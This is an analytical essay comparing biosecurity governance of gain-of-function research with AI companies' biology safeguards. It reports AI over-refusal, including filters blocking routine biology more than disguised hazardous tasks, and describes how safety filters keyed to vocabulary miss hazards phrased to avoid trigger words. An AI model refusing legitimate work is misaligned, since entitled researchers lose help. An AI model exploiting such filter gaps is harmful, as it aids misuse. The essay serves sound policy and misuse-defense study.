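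A supporter of the order could answer that a temporary halt is a precaution that does little harm while officials sort the dangerous projects from the rest. (A later section discusses whether a funding ban is good policy.) That answer would be stronger if the sorting had led to a sharper definition, but the drug resistance category in the 2026 policy is nearly identical to the one that covered the tuberculosis projects. Reviewers do now have the explanations of likelihood and of societal consequences, but the text still fits arguments on both sides. A tuberculosis researcher could argue that a strain resistant to a drug adds little danger when such strains already circulate. An official could reply that the disease killed 1.3 million people in a year and that any additional resistance is serious.

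Lipsitch, who had given the 2024 policy an A minus, was less sure of its successor. The range of ways to implement it runs "from too permissive to too restrictive", he said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), an extract from a news report that the Society of Environmental Journalists republished. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, said in the same report that she thought the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. Good guidance from agencies would resolve much of Lipsitch's objection, and the policy requires them to publish guidance within 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. Gronvall's objection is harder to fix, because a chilling effect begins before any official has made a decision. Scientists who fear a five-year ban may choose another subject, leaving no record of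 the studies they dropped.

NIH's director welcomed the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but the microbiologists' society still expects its broad categories to hold back work on infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

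### Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic went through a similar change in a few months. For years its classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, much as the DURC policies had concentrated on 15 agents. When it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic said it no longer trusted such a narrow filter, because its models had become better at real scientific work and it worried that well-resourced attackers might want help with risky biological research. It had tested the underlying model on one step in designing the harmless viruses that deliver gene therapies, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The model did better than specialized software, without any training for the task.

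Anthropic therefore sent most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users when this happened. It acknowledged that the filter was too broad, but wrote in August that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the filter, although most users had no interest in biology. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of the safeguards, which also covered hacking and attempts to copy the model's abilities. But for people who did ask about biology, the filter was close to a ban on the subject. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

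The August 7 revision shows how a company can narrow a definition. The classifier learns from what Anthropic calls a constitution, a set of written rules about which content to allow. Staff rewrote those rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin around the content it means to block, where the classifier blocks requests even though they are very probably harmless. This margin was wide at launch, and staff made it much narrower in August.

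These changes cut redirections by about 85%. People could then get help from Fable 5 with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors could use it for more clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked, and Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic's August post applied the 85% figure to all biology redirections across its products. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither post gives the number of harmless requests that the filter still blocks, or the share of dangerous ones that it catches. Anthropic did check that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but "generally" could cover a wide range of detection rates. Without both figures, an outsider can't tell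 how much of the improvement came from a better filter and how much from a more lenient one.

Little has changed since then for working scientists. With Fable 5.1, questions about research and development in the life sciences still went to Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, says that Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and biomedical organizations can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. For everyone else, the restrictions still roughly separate learning biology from doing biological research.

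That line works fairly well for a filter because a single message often shows its subject and level. A message seldom shows what the sender expects to happen, which a reviewer would need to know to apply the 2026 test of outcomes. But the line also puts nearly all professional biologists on the wrong side. A company could draw it more finely by naming types of task, as Fink's committee named types of experiment, and Anthropic's rewritten rules seem to be a step in that direction.

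### Filters that respond to vocabulary

*BioSecBench-Refusal* is a set of 107 tasks for measuring whether AI agents refuse the right biology work. LatchBio, a company that makes data software for biologists, created it with its partner American Wetware. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes how 14 specialists wrote the tasks. Sixty-one are routine analyses adapted from published research. The other 46 are invented scenarios that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, and the specialists avoided words that would obviously set off a filter. The testers ran 16 configurations, each a model combined with the software that lets it carry out tasks.

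The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. With such a filter, a refusal makes it slightly more likely that the task was legitimate. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most in both groups.

Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had done any reasoning. For example, the filter on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stopped 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. LatchBio concludes that filters respond to surface wording, so they might block a routine task because it contains the word "pathogen" but miss a hazard inside a data file.

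Configurations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio takes this as a sign that the same vocabulary triggers both kinds of refusal, but a strict filter would refuse more of everything even if it understood biology well. Better evidence that vocabulary triggers refusals is the higher refusal rate for routine tasks than for hazardous ones. The study's design contributes to that difference, because the specialists kept suspicious words out of the hazardous tasks but not the routine ones. The comparison is still fair, since real attackers would presumably avoid those words too.

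Counting every refusal of a routine task as an error is less fair. The gap between routine and hazardous tasks grew as the work required stricter laboratory precautions, up to the second-highest of the four standard levels. Some of that work is professional research on dangerous pathogens, which a company may have decided to block for unverified users even though it knows that most of them are honest. LatchBio and its partner also have a stake in the result. American Wetware's Patrick Boyle, who worked on the project, described using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 as a daily frustration. Newer models and filters have also replaced some of those in the test.

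The testers also asked the agents to judge whether each task should be accepted, without carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, recognized between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks this way, a small gain over the 13% they recognized when they had to do the work. But in one setup, GPT-5.5 and its filter together refused 60% of the routine tasks. The filters also stopped so many tasks that few of the models' own judgments were left to study. For a misuse team, the results suggest that more reasoning may help but is unlikely to replace better information about the project.

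### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better filter than these would produce mostly false alarms, because so few people are trying to build a weapon. As a made-up example, suppose a company receives 10 million biology requests, 10 of which are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

- Malicious requests flagged: 95% of 10, so 9 or 10.
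- Harmless requests flagged: 1% of 9,999,990, so about 100,000.

Roughly 1 in 10,500 flagged requests is malicious. Cutting the false alarms by 85%, as Anthropic did with its redirections, would still leave 15,000 of them, or about 1,600 for each malicious request caught. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would catch less than half a malicious request more. The ratio depends heavily on the number of attackers, which nobody knows. With 1,000 malicious requests instead of 10, and the original number of false alarms, about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

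Reviewing 100,000 flags at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. Five full-time reviewers could read every flag if the 10 million requests arrived over a year, but the company would need about a thousand reviewers if they arrived in a day. Either way, the reviewers would see thousands of harmless requests in a row, and people who almost never find anything tend to stop looking carefully.

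A flag alone therefore can't justify a severe response. Sending 100,000 people to a slightly weaker model is a nuisance, but banning them or reporting them to the police would be indefensible. This is why Anthropic's redirections make sense, even if they annoy biologists. Severe measures should wait for a second check that uses information the filter didn't have. If reviewers were as accurate as the filter and made independent mistakes, they would reduce the 100,000 false alarms to about 1,000 and keep 9 of the real cases. But a reviewer who reads only the same message will be misled by the same words, so the mistakes won't be independent. The account's earlier requests, or evidence of where the user works, would help much more than a second opinion on the same message.

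Privacy rules affect whether reviewers can see that information. At the June launch, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. In September it announced a system for business customers that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic says the customer will carry out any human review by default. A customer knows its employees far better than Anthropic does, which should make harmless requests easier to clear, but the arrangement is worse if the person misusing the model is in charge of the customer's organization.

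Human review of flags also can't show what the filter missed. In the invented example, the filter misses about half a request among the 9.9 million it passes, so staff could read random samples for years without finding one. A misuse team has to write its own disguised requests and count how many get through, as the specialists did for *BioSecBench-Refusal*. Biology reviewers could test themselves the same way by mixing invented proposals among the real ones.

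## Weighing benefits against risks, and pausing research

Some dangerous research is worth the risk, so calling an experiment dangerous doesn't settle whether anyone should do it. Biology's longest argument about this was over gain-of-function research on flu. Scientists, and later governments, disagreed about whether a better chance of preparing for a pandemic justified a small chance of causing one.

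### The bird flu experiments

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. In 2012 two laboratories reported versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the scientists wanted to find genetic markers of spread between mammals so that health officials could watch for them in wild viruses.

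Officials used the results. Flu specialists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported sending teams to Cambodia after such markers turned up in viruses there. The markers might also help governments choose which strains to make vaccines against before an outbreak. The experiments also proved that H5N1 needed only a few mutations to spread between mammals, which nobody could have proved without making the virus. At the time, some experts doubted that H5N1 was a major pandemic threat. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two teams, writes in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that flu pandemics have arisen naturally about every 30 years, and he expects the next one to come from nature, not a laboratory.

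In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby supported nearly all research on dangerous pathogens but argued against creating new ones that could start a pandemic. A worker could catch the virus and carry it home. Someone could also steal it or recreate it from the published method, which would remain available permanently.

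They also objected to comparing these experiments with doing nothing. Money for flu research is limited, so the fair comparison is with whatever else the money would fund, such as safer virology or better surveillance. Scientists often defend risky research by saying it may lead to unexpected discoveries, but safer research may lead to them too.

*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) draws a similar rule from the Nuremberg Code. An experiment may put lives at risk only if its benefits are large enough to offset the risk and no safer method would provide them. As the ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* notes, the Code was meant for research on human subjects, and Lipsitch and Galvani extend it to risky research in general. The extension seems fair, since the bystanders such research puts at risk never agreed to take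 part.

The weakest argument for the experiments is that they improve surveillance. Scientists had never identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began. A mutation that makes one strain more dangerous may do nothing in another, and the virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked a well-known warning marker. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) found no evidence that the markers had improved anyone's decisions, including the CDC's. The experiments' value for choosing vaccine strains in advance is also doubtful, because it depends on the same markers.

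### Two estimates of the same risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted numbers, because years of argument in words had settled nothing. They used the insurer's definition of risk, probability times consequence:

expected deaths = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide × number of people who catch it × share of them who die

Their inputs came from past accidents and past pandemics.

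- **Infection of a worker.** US laboratories handling the most closely regulated pathogens reported 4 infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Records from one federal institute gave 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.
- **Worldwide spread.** Simple models gave a chance of 5% to 60%, and a more detailed simulation gave 10% to 20%.
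- **People who catch it.** Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world, which then had about 7 billion people.
- **Share who die.** They used 1% to 60%. The top of the range is the death rate among known H5N1 cases.

Based on the laboratory records, each laboratory-year carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Based on the institute's records, the expected toll was 10,000 to over 10 million deaths per worker-year. (The paper gives 2 million as the lowest toll of a pandemic, but its inputs produce about 17 million. The expected toll of 2,000 matches the larger number, so the error doesn't affect the result.) The ranges are so wide mainly because nobody knew how deadly the new virus would be in people.

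Fouchier kept the formula and replaced most of the inputs with figures for his own laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam.

| Fouchier's adjustment | His basis | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 1 infection per 70,000 worker-years | None of the reported infections from 2004 to 2010 involved a virus | The count includes everyone with permission to enter, however rarely they do, and many infections go unreported |
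| Divide by 10 for better equipment and training | His assumption | The number is arbitrary |
| Divide by about 3 for vaccinated staff | Flu vaccines are about 65% effective | Many workers in the accident records already had vaccines, so this counts the benefit twice |
| Divide by 5 for antiviral drugs | Early treatment is about 80% effective | It helps only if someone notices the exposure |
| Divide spread by 100 because treated workers shed less virus | An assumption drawn from several studies | A factor of 5 to 8 is more likely |
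| Divide spread by 100 for quarantine | A worker would meet one person at most, instead of about 100 | There are no data for this, and the infection may spread before anyone notices |
| Divide spread by 2 because the virus is adapted to ferrets | It spreads less well in ferrets than ordinary human flu | The experiments were supposed to predict spread in people |

Fouchier concluded that a lab worker's infection would spread to others less than once every 33 billion years. He called the risk negligible, since the Earth is about 5 billion years old. He didn't calculate a death toll, but he argued that a 60% fatality rate was far too high because mild cases go uncounted. Lipsitch and Inglesby saw little evidence that many cases had been missed.

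Their estimates of the chance of a pandemic per worker-year are about 2 billion times his. The choice of accident records explains a factor of about 700, and vaccines and drugs explain another factor of 14. The remaining factor of 200,000 comes from the other four adjustments, which rest largely on assumptions.

We also learn less from leaving out the bacterial infections than it seems. With no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as three divided by 2,044, or about 0.15% per laboratory-year, which is not much below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby started with.

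A bigger problem is that Fouchier multiplied his safeguards together as if they would fail independently. Suppose one infected worker in 20 doesn't realize it and so gets neither drugs nor quarantine. Leaving aside any help from the vaccine, even perfect treatment and quarantine of the other 19 would reduce the risk of spread only by a factor of 20, whereas Fouchier's two factors of 100 reduce it by 10,000. Safeguards inside a laboratory also do nothing once the pathogen has left it. In three CDC accidents publicized in 2014, staff sent out dangerous material they believed was harmless.

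Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figures aren't convincing either, since they depend on the assumption that a virus would spread like ordinary pandemic flu while remaining as deadly as H5N1. If we grant Fouchier a tenfold reduction in risk for his laboratory's precautions and an eightfold one for reduced shedding, and assume that only one ferret-adapted virus in four is dangerous to people, the expected toll falls to between 6 and about 4,400 deaths per laboratory-year. That is still a lot for one laboratory's experiments, so only large benefits could justify them.

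Fouchier's argument about ferrets weakens that case. If viruses adapted to ferrets are usually mild in people, the experiments are safer, but the markers found in them are also poor warnings. If one in four of these viruses is dangerous to people, three out of every four warnings would send officials after a strain that poses little threat.

### The pause of 2014

Flu researchers had already paused work voluntarily once. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that 39 of them agreed in January 2012 to a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible, but the pause lasted a year.

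In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that summer, the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make these viruses more harmful or better at spreading between mammals through the air. The government asked researchers who already had grants for such work to pause it voluntarily. Surveillance, vaccine development and most tests of natural viruses could continue, and an agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

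NIH first identified 18 projects that fell under the pause, out of more than 250 with influenza or a coronavirus in the title. In December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins said the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. NIH had therefore judged nearly half of a fairly small group worth allowing. Opponents of the pause had warned that it would damage laboratories and careers. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported it, but wanted officials to clarify its limits quickly so that other flu work could resume.

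The pause was meant to give the government time for a proper risk assessment. NIH commissioned one from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which delivered more than 1,000 pages in 2016. Gryphon found the data on human error in laboratories too poor to predict how often accidents would cause infections, so it compared altered viruses with natural ones rather than estimating the absolute risk. It concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function experiments, including some that make coronaviruses or bird flu more transmissible, would add much to the danger of a pandemic. It also found benefits, especially for producing flu vaccines and developing animal models of disease.

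This helped officials decide which experiments needed attention, but it didn't settle the main dispute between Fouchier and his critics, which was about the absolute risk. Gryphon had found that nobody could estimate that risk reliably. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the NSABB recommended ending the pause once the health department had a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals. The department adopted the P3CO framework and lifted the pause in December 2017.

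By 2022, P3CO reviewers had considered only three projects. Scientists may have avoided work that needed review, or funders may have referred too little of it. Three cases in about five years are too few for anyone to work out how the reviewers weighed benefits against risks, or for a scientist to predict which experiments would pass.

### From review to prohibition

*The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, an editorial from 2023, says the dispute was never resolved and that Covid reignited it. The suspension of May 2025 resembled the 2014 pause, but the policy of July 2026 went further. The U.S. Government now holds that the benefits of dangerous gain-of-function research clearly don't outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do it "in any circumstance". Officials made this judgment once for all such projects, rather than for each one separately.

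Scientists still have to weigh benefits against risks for research that might turn out to be DGOF, and the independent review body should respond within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency. But the plan scientists submit has to show how the project will avoid becoming DGOF. It can't propose to do such research under stricter safety measures, as a laboratory like Fouchier's might have done. The policy also doesn't require the numerical estimates that Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted. In 2014 they thought the risks of making bird flu more transmissible outweighed the benefits, but they didn't support permanently ending all the research covered by the pause.

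Covid showed how fast a respiratory virus can spread worldwide and how much damage it can do. It is evidence about the chance of a laboratory accident only if the virus came from a laboratory, and US intelligence agencies have disagreed about whether it did. The missing data on human error would have been more useful for settling the earlier dispute.

Lost trust explains the change better. The 2025 order blamed the previous administration for weak oversight and for funding research in China. The 2026 policy requires scientists to certify their answers under penalty of law, and lets the review body audit up to a quarter of the statements declaring a project not dangerous. Officials would have less need for such checks if they trusted scientists to report the risks of their own work.

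A ban can still be sensible without new evidence. If nobody can estimate a risk and the worst outcome is a pandemic, refusing to fund a few experiments is a precaution that sacrifices little. That is a good argument for a narrow ban on work like the ferret experiments, but a much weaker one for a ban worded loosely enough to cover tuberculosis research, because stopping that research also leads to deaths.

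### How AI labs act when they can't rule out a risk

AI companies also have to act without knowing the risk. Some have written down in advance which model abilities would require stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

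In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for these protections, though it hadn't established that it had. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a precautionary approach.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in place since April 2025, has levels called High and Critical. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. It requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even one it doesn't plan to release. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could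 help a novice cause severe harm. It later applied the same reasoning to hacking, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability.

Fouchier and his critics disagreed about who had to prove what. He thought that properly equipped laboratories should resume work, while they wanted it to stop until someone had assessed it credibly. The AI labs have sided with the critics, but they have given up less by being cautious. A flu laboratory could lose a whole project to the pause, whereas Anthropic still released Opus 4, with protections that it says came at a reasonable cost. Labs would find it harder to stay cautious if withholding the model were the only adequate response.

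### Uplift studies in 2025 and 2026

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the laboratory trial of 153 novices mentioned earlier, the largest such trial made public. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that model the process of making a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They worked alone and had no training except in safety and the use of AI. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models, without safety classifiers, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

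Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the group without AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a doubling. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

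*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The fourfold gain mentioned earlier is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

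The finding about safeguards should worry misuse teams more. Almost 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The safeguards evidently didn't hinder them much, though this isn't a measured failure rate, because some questions may not have triggered any safeguards.

Neither study comes close to the higher threshold, which concerns skilled teams. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting more than new basic skills. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so by December 2026 the evidence is well over a year old. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial that had the same problem, because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

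Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan, on paper, how to re-create a historical pandemic virus. The trial compared the new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. If Beam helps no more than Kimi K3, releasing it adds little danger, even if both are dangerous.

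Lipsitch and Inglesby asked for the same kind of comparison when they weighed flu experiments against their alternatives. It works well for one decision but badly for a long series, because ten models in a row could each pass by being only slightly more helpful than the last, and the total increase could still be large. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons avoids this by comparing models with the best ones available in 2023. A lab could report both a comparison with a fixed baseline, to show how dangerous the model is, and a comparison with existing models, to show how much its own decision matters.

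### Whether fixing thresholds in advance helps

Biologists had no agreed limit when the flu dispute began, so each side could choose its inputs knowing which conclusion they would support. Fouchier once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and later argued that it probably wouldn't spread well between people. A threshold written before the tests makes that kind of shift easier to see. It can also push a company to prepare, and Anthropic credits its policy with helping it develop its classifiers faster.

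But it's still hard to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. OpenAI's threshold is no clearer, since according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices or all of them.

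*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tries to fix this. It counts only weapons that could cause at least 100 casualties, measures uplift against publicly available sources, and evaluates how often users would succeed. Definitions like these would have helped in the flu dispute, where people could agree that a risk was "low" while meaning very different numbers. But someone still has to choose the success rate that triggers action, and trials have to be large enough to detect it. Nine people finished the core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which was too small to determine even whether AI doubled participants' chances of success.

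Companies can also rewrite their own thresholds. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. On May 14, 2025, the month it first used the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic changed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024, after finishing some tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Other changes were hard to object to. For example, Anthropic admitted that its tests couldn't measure a safety margin it had promised.

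The February 2026 rewrite was more fundamental. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that a careful company that pauses alone may just let careless ones take the lead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, considers honesty about such limits better than promises that a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Lipsitch and Inglesby similarly worried that flu research would move to other countries, but the US pause had more force than one company's would, because the government was a major funder of the work.

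A pause also needs an end condition tied to the risk. The 2014 pause ended when a review process was ready, even though the central estimate was still missing. If an AI lab delays a release, it should say beforehand what test result would let it go ahead, and choose a test it can finish while the model is still current.

The flu estimates suggest that misuse teams should also check whether their safeguards fail independently. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of protection, each meant to catch misuse that the others missed. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and the layers failed independently, only 1 attack in 10,000 would succeed. But if 5% of attacks used a disguise that fooled all four layers, about 500 in 10,000 would succeed. A misuse team can learn which case is closer to the truth by running the disguised requests from its filter tests against all four layers together, a kind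 of test that Fouchier did not have for drugs and quarantine.

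## Committees that review their own institution's work

Almost every American research university has to maintain an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which makes the first decision on whether a hazardous biology experiment may go ahead. Most of its members have the same employer as the scientist proposing the experiment. An AI lab could use a similar committee for its own hazardous tests, but biology's experience suggests that the committee will do little good unless people outside the lab can see whether it meets and what it decides.

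### A system designed for accidents

In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford University worked out how to insert foreign DNA into bacteria. A panel chaired by one of them, Paul Berg, warned in 1974 that some of the new combinations could be hazardous. Its members worried, for example, that a bacterium engineered to resist antibiotics might escape. In 1975 Berg chaired a meeting at the Asilomar conference center in California on how the research could continue safely. According to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), some people wanted technicians, custodians and members of the public to attend, but the participants were mostly senior scientists.

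The NIH Guidelines followed in 1976 and largely left institutions to police themselves through their own committees. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an independent commission to regulate genetic engineering instead, but major scientific organizations rallied to defeat the proposal.

Asilomar's organizers had left biological weapons off the agenda. The meeting mainly recommended containment, with more barriers around riskier organisms. Barriers protect people nearby from a leak, but they don't stop a scientist who wants to cause harm or a stranger who misuses the published results. Decades later, NIH (2018) proposed amending the Guidelines to make clear that their focus is biosafety.

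By then, the Fink committee had proposed that the review committees also be the first to review experiments that someone could misuse, because they see research at its earliest stage. The idea was reasonable if the committees were already doing their original job well.

### What a committee can ask for

According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, an IBC must have at least five members with suitable expertise, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community. Some institutions also employ a biosafety officer, who inspects laboratories and helps scientists prepare their plans.

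The scientist submits a protocol that describes the organism, the changes to it, the work and the proposed level of containment. At Virginia Tech these protocols were 50 to 100 pages long. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired the committee there, told Undark that he gave each protocol to members who knew the subject, or to someone at another university if nobody on the committee did. The members then considered the scientist's experience, training and laboratory space.

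These committees can approve the work, approve it with conditions or postpone a decision until they know more. A condition might be stricter containment, vaccination of the staff or extra training. In a draft template for committee minutes, NIH (2026) advises committees to have a formal way of checking that scientists meet the conditions. For example, the biosafety officer might inspect the safety cabinets before anyone starts work. Committees also review accidents and the results of laboratory inspections.

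NIH can withdraw funding from an institution that ignores the Guidelines. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005) reported that NIH had done so only once in about 30 years, in a case where a professor had taken a gene-therapy study abroad to avoid review.

### The requests for minutes

In January 2004 Edward Hammond, director of a small watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, faxed nearly 400 committees to ask for the minutes of their last two meetings. The Guidelines required institutions to give minutes to anyone who asked. He was looking for information about biological weapons, but he found some committees barely existed.

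About 80% of universities eventually replied, compared with 45% of biotechnology companies. Only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones produced minutes that showed members reviewing research. An officer at the University of Hawaii sent minutes of two meetings and later acknowledged writing them from memory for Hammond.

*Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (Hammond, 2007) gave Congress more examples. Utah State University said its committee had approved at least 48 protocols before the committee was organized. At the committee's first meeting, its leaders gave members a list of the protocols they had supposedly approved. AlphaVax, a company with about $42 million in NIH grants, wrote to a scientist that its committee had met and approved a change to a project, although no meeting had taken place.

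The Sunshine Project judged that fewer than 5% of 439 committees provided adequate public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. That figure measures openness, and a secretive committee may still review research properly. Rockefeller University had only one set of minutes for four and a half years, but told Field that its committee had reviewed 161 protocols in that time, mostly by email. NIH objected that committees have to meet. Nobody outside Rockefeller could tell whether the email reviews were careful, though they may have been.

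Hammond ran a second survey in 2006 and analyzed it with Margaret Race, an ecologist at the SETI Institute in California. For each of 100 institutions with laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels, they searched the minutes for every federal grant that seemed to need such a laboratory. Only two institutions had minutes that covered all of these grants, so Hammond told Congress that outsiders could verify proper oversight in just 2% of cases.

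This is too harsh, because 32 of the 100 institutions had no such grants to find. At the other 68, the minutes covered at least half of the grants in 13 cases, fewer than half in 28 and none in 27. That is still a poor result, though some of the missing projects may have been reviewed but described too vaguely in the minutes to match, since only 27% of the committees routinely named the pathogens they discussed. Race and Hammond published their evaluation in 2008, and CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2008) announced a talk that February in which Race was to argue that the system needed immediate improvement or replacement.

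Hammond was a campaigner and chose his examples to make a case, but other researchers found similar faults. They surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010, according to Undark. Many of those that replied weren't training their members or were approving research without the full committee, both of which broke NIH's rules. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to make sure the relevant experiments reached the committee.

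A committee that did meet could also make mistakes. Hammond testified that the University of Wisconsin's committee had approved Ebola research in a less secure laboratory than the Guidelines required. NIH, which was paying for the work, didn't notice.

NIH preferred advice to punishment. *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson 2004) gave committees guidance eleven days after Hammond's first formal complaint. NIH also investigated his other complaints, and in one case from around 2007 it made Virginia Tech's committee review all the relevant research on campus again. But it waited for problems to come to its attention. In 2022 an NIH official told Undark that the agency didn't audit committees, because that "isn't really our role as a funder".

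### The case for local review

Some evidence supports the committees' defenders. *Biotechnology* (1987), a report by GAO, the investigative office of Congress, surveyed the chairs of 261 committees and concluded that the committees generally followed the Guidelines. It called the safety record of recombinant DNA research exemplary, but didn't attribute it entirely to the committees. Many scientists thought the work posed little risk, and much of it was exempt from review. GAO also relied on the chairs' accounts of their own committees, and Hammond's requests showed how far such accounts could differ from the files.

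The members' local knowledge is an advantage. They know the building and the people, and they can suggest changes before a scientist has spent any money. W. Emmett Barkley, who directed laboratory safety at a large private research funder, feared that a law would discourage scientists from discussing risks openly. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, argued that institutions already have good reason to take safety seriously, because a weak committee can cause so much trouble.

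The outside members also seem to help, although few are ordinary local residents. In GAO's survey, they came mostly from genetic engineering. The Sunshine Project found that the outsiders at the University of California, Davis included a biosafety officer from Berkeley and an employee of a local biotechnology company. About 70% of the committee chairs said outsiders made the review of colleagues' proposals more impartial, and 76% would have kept them even if it weren't required. At a Columbia University meeting that Undark attended, a community member with clinical research experience asked whether a laboratory could keep two dangerous coronaviruses from mixing.

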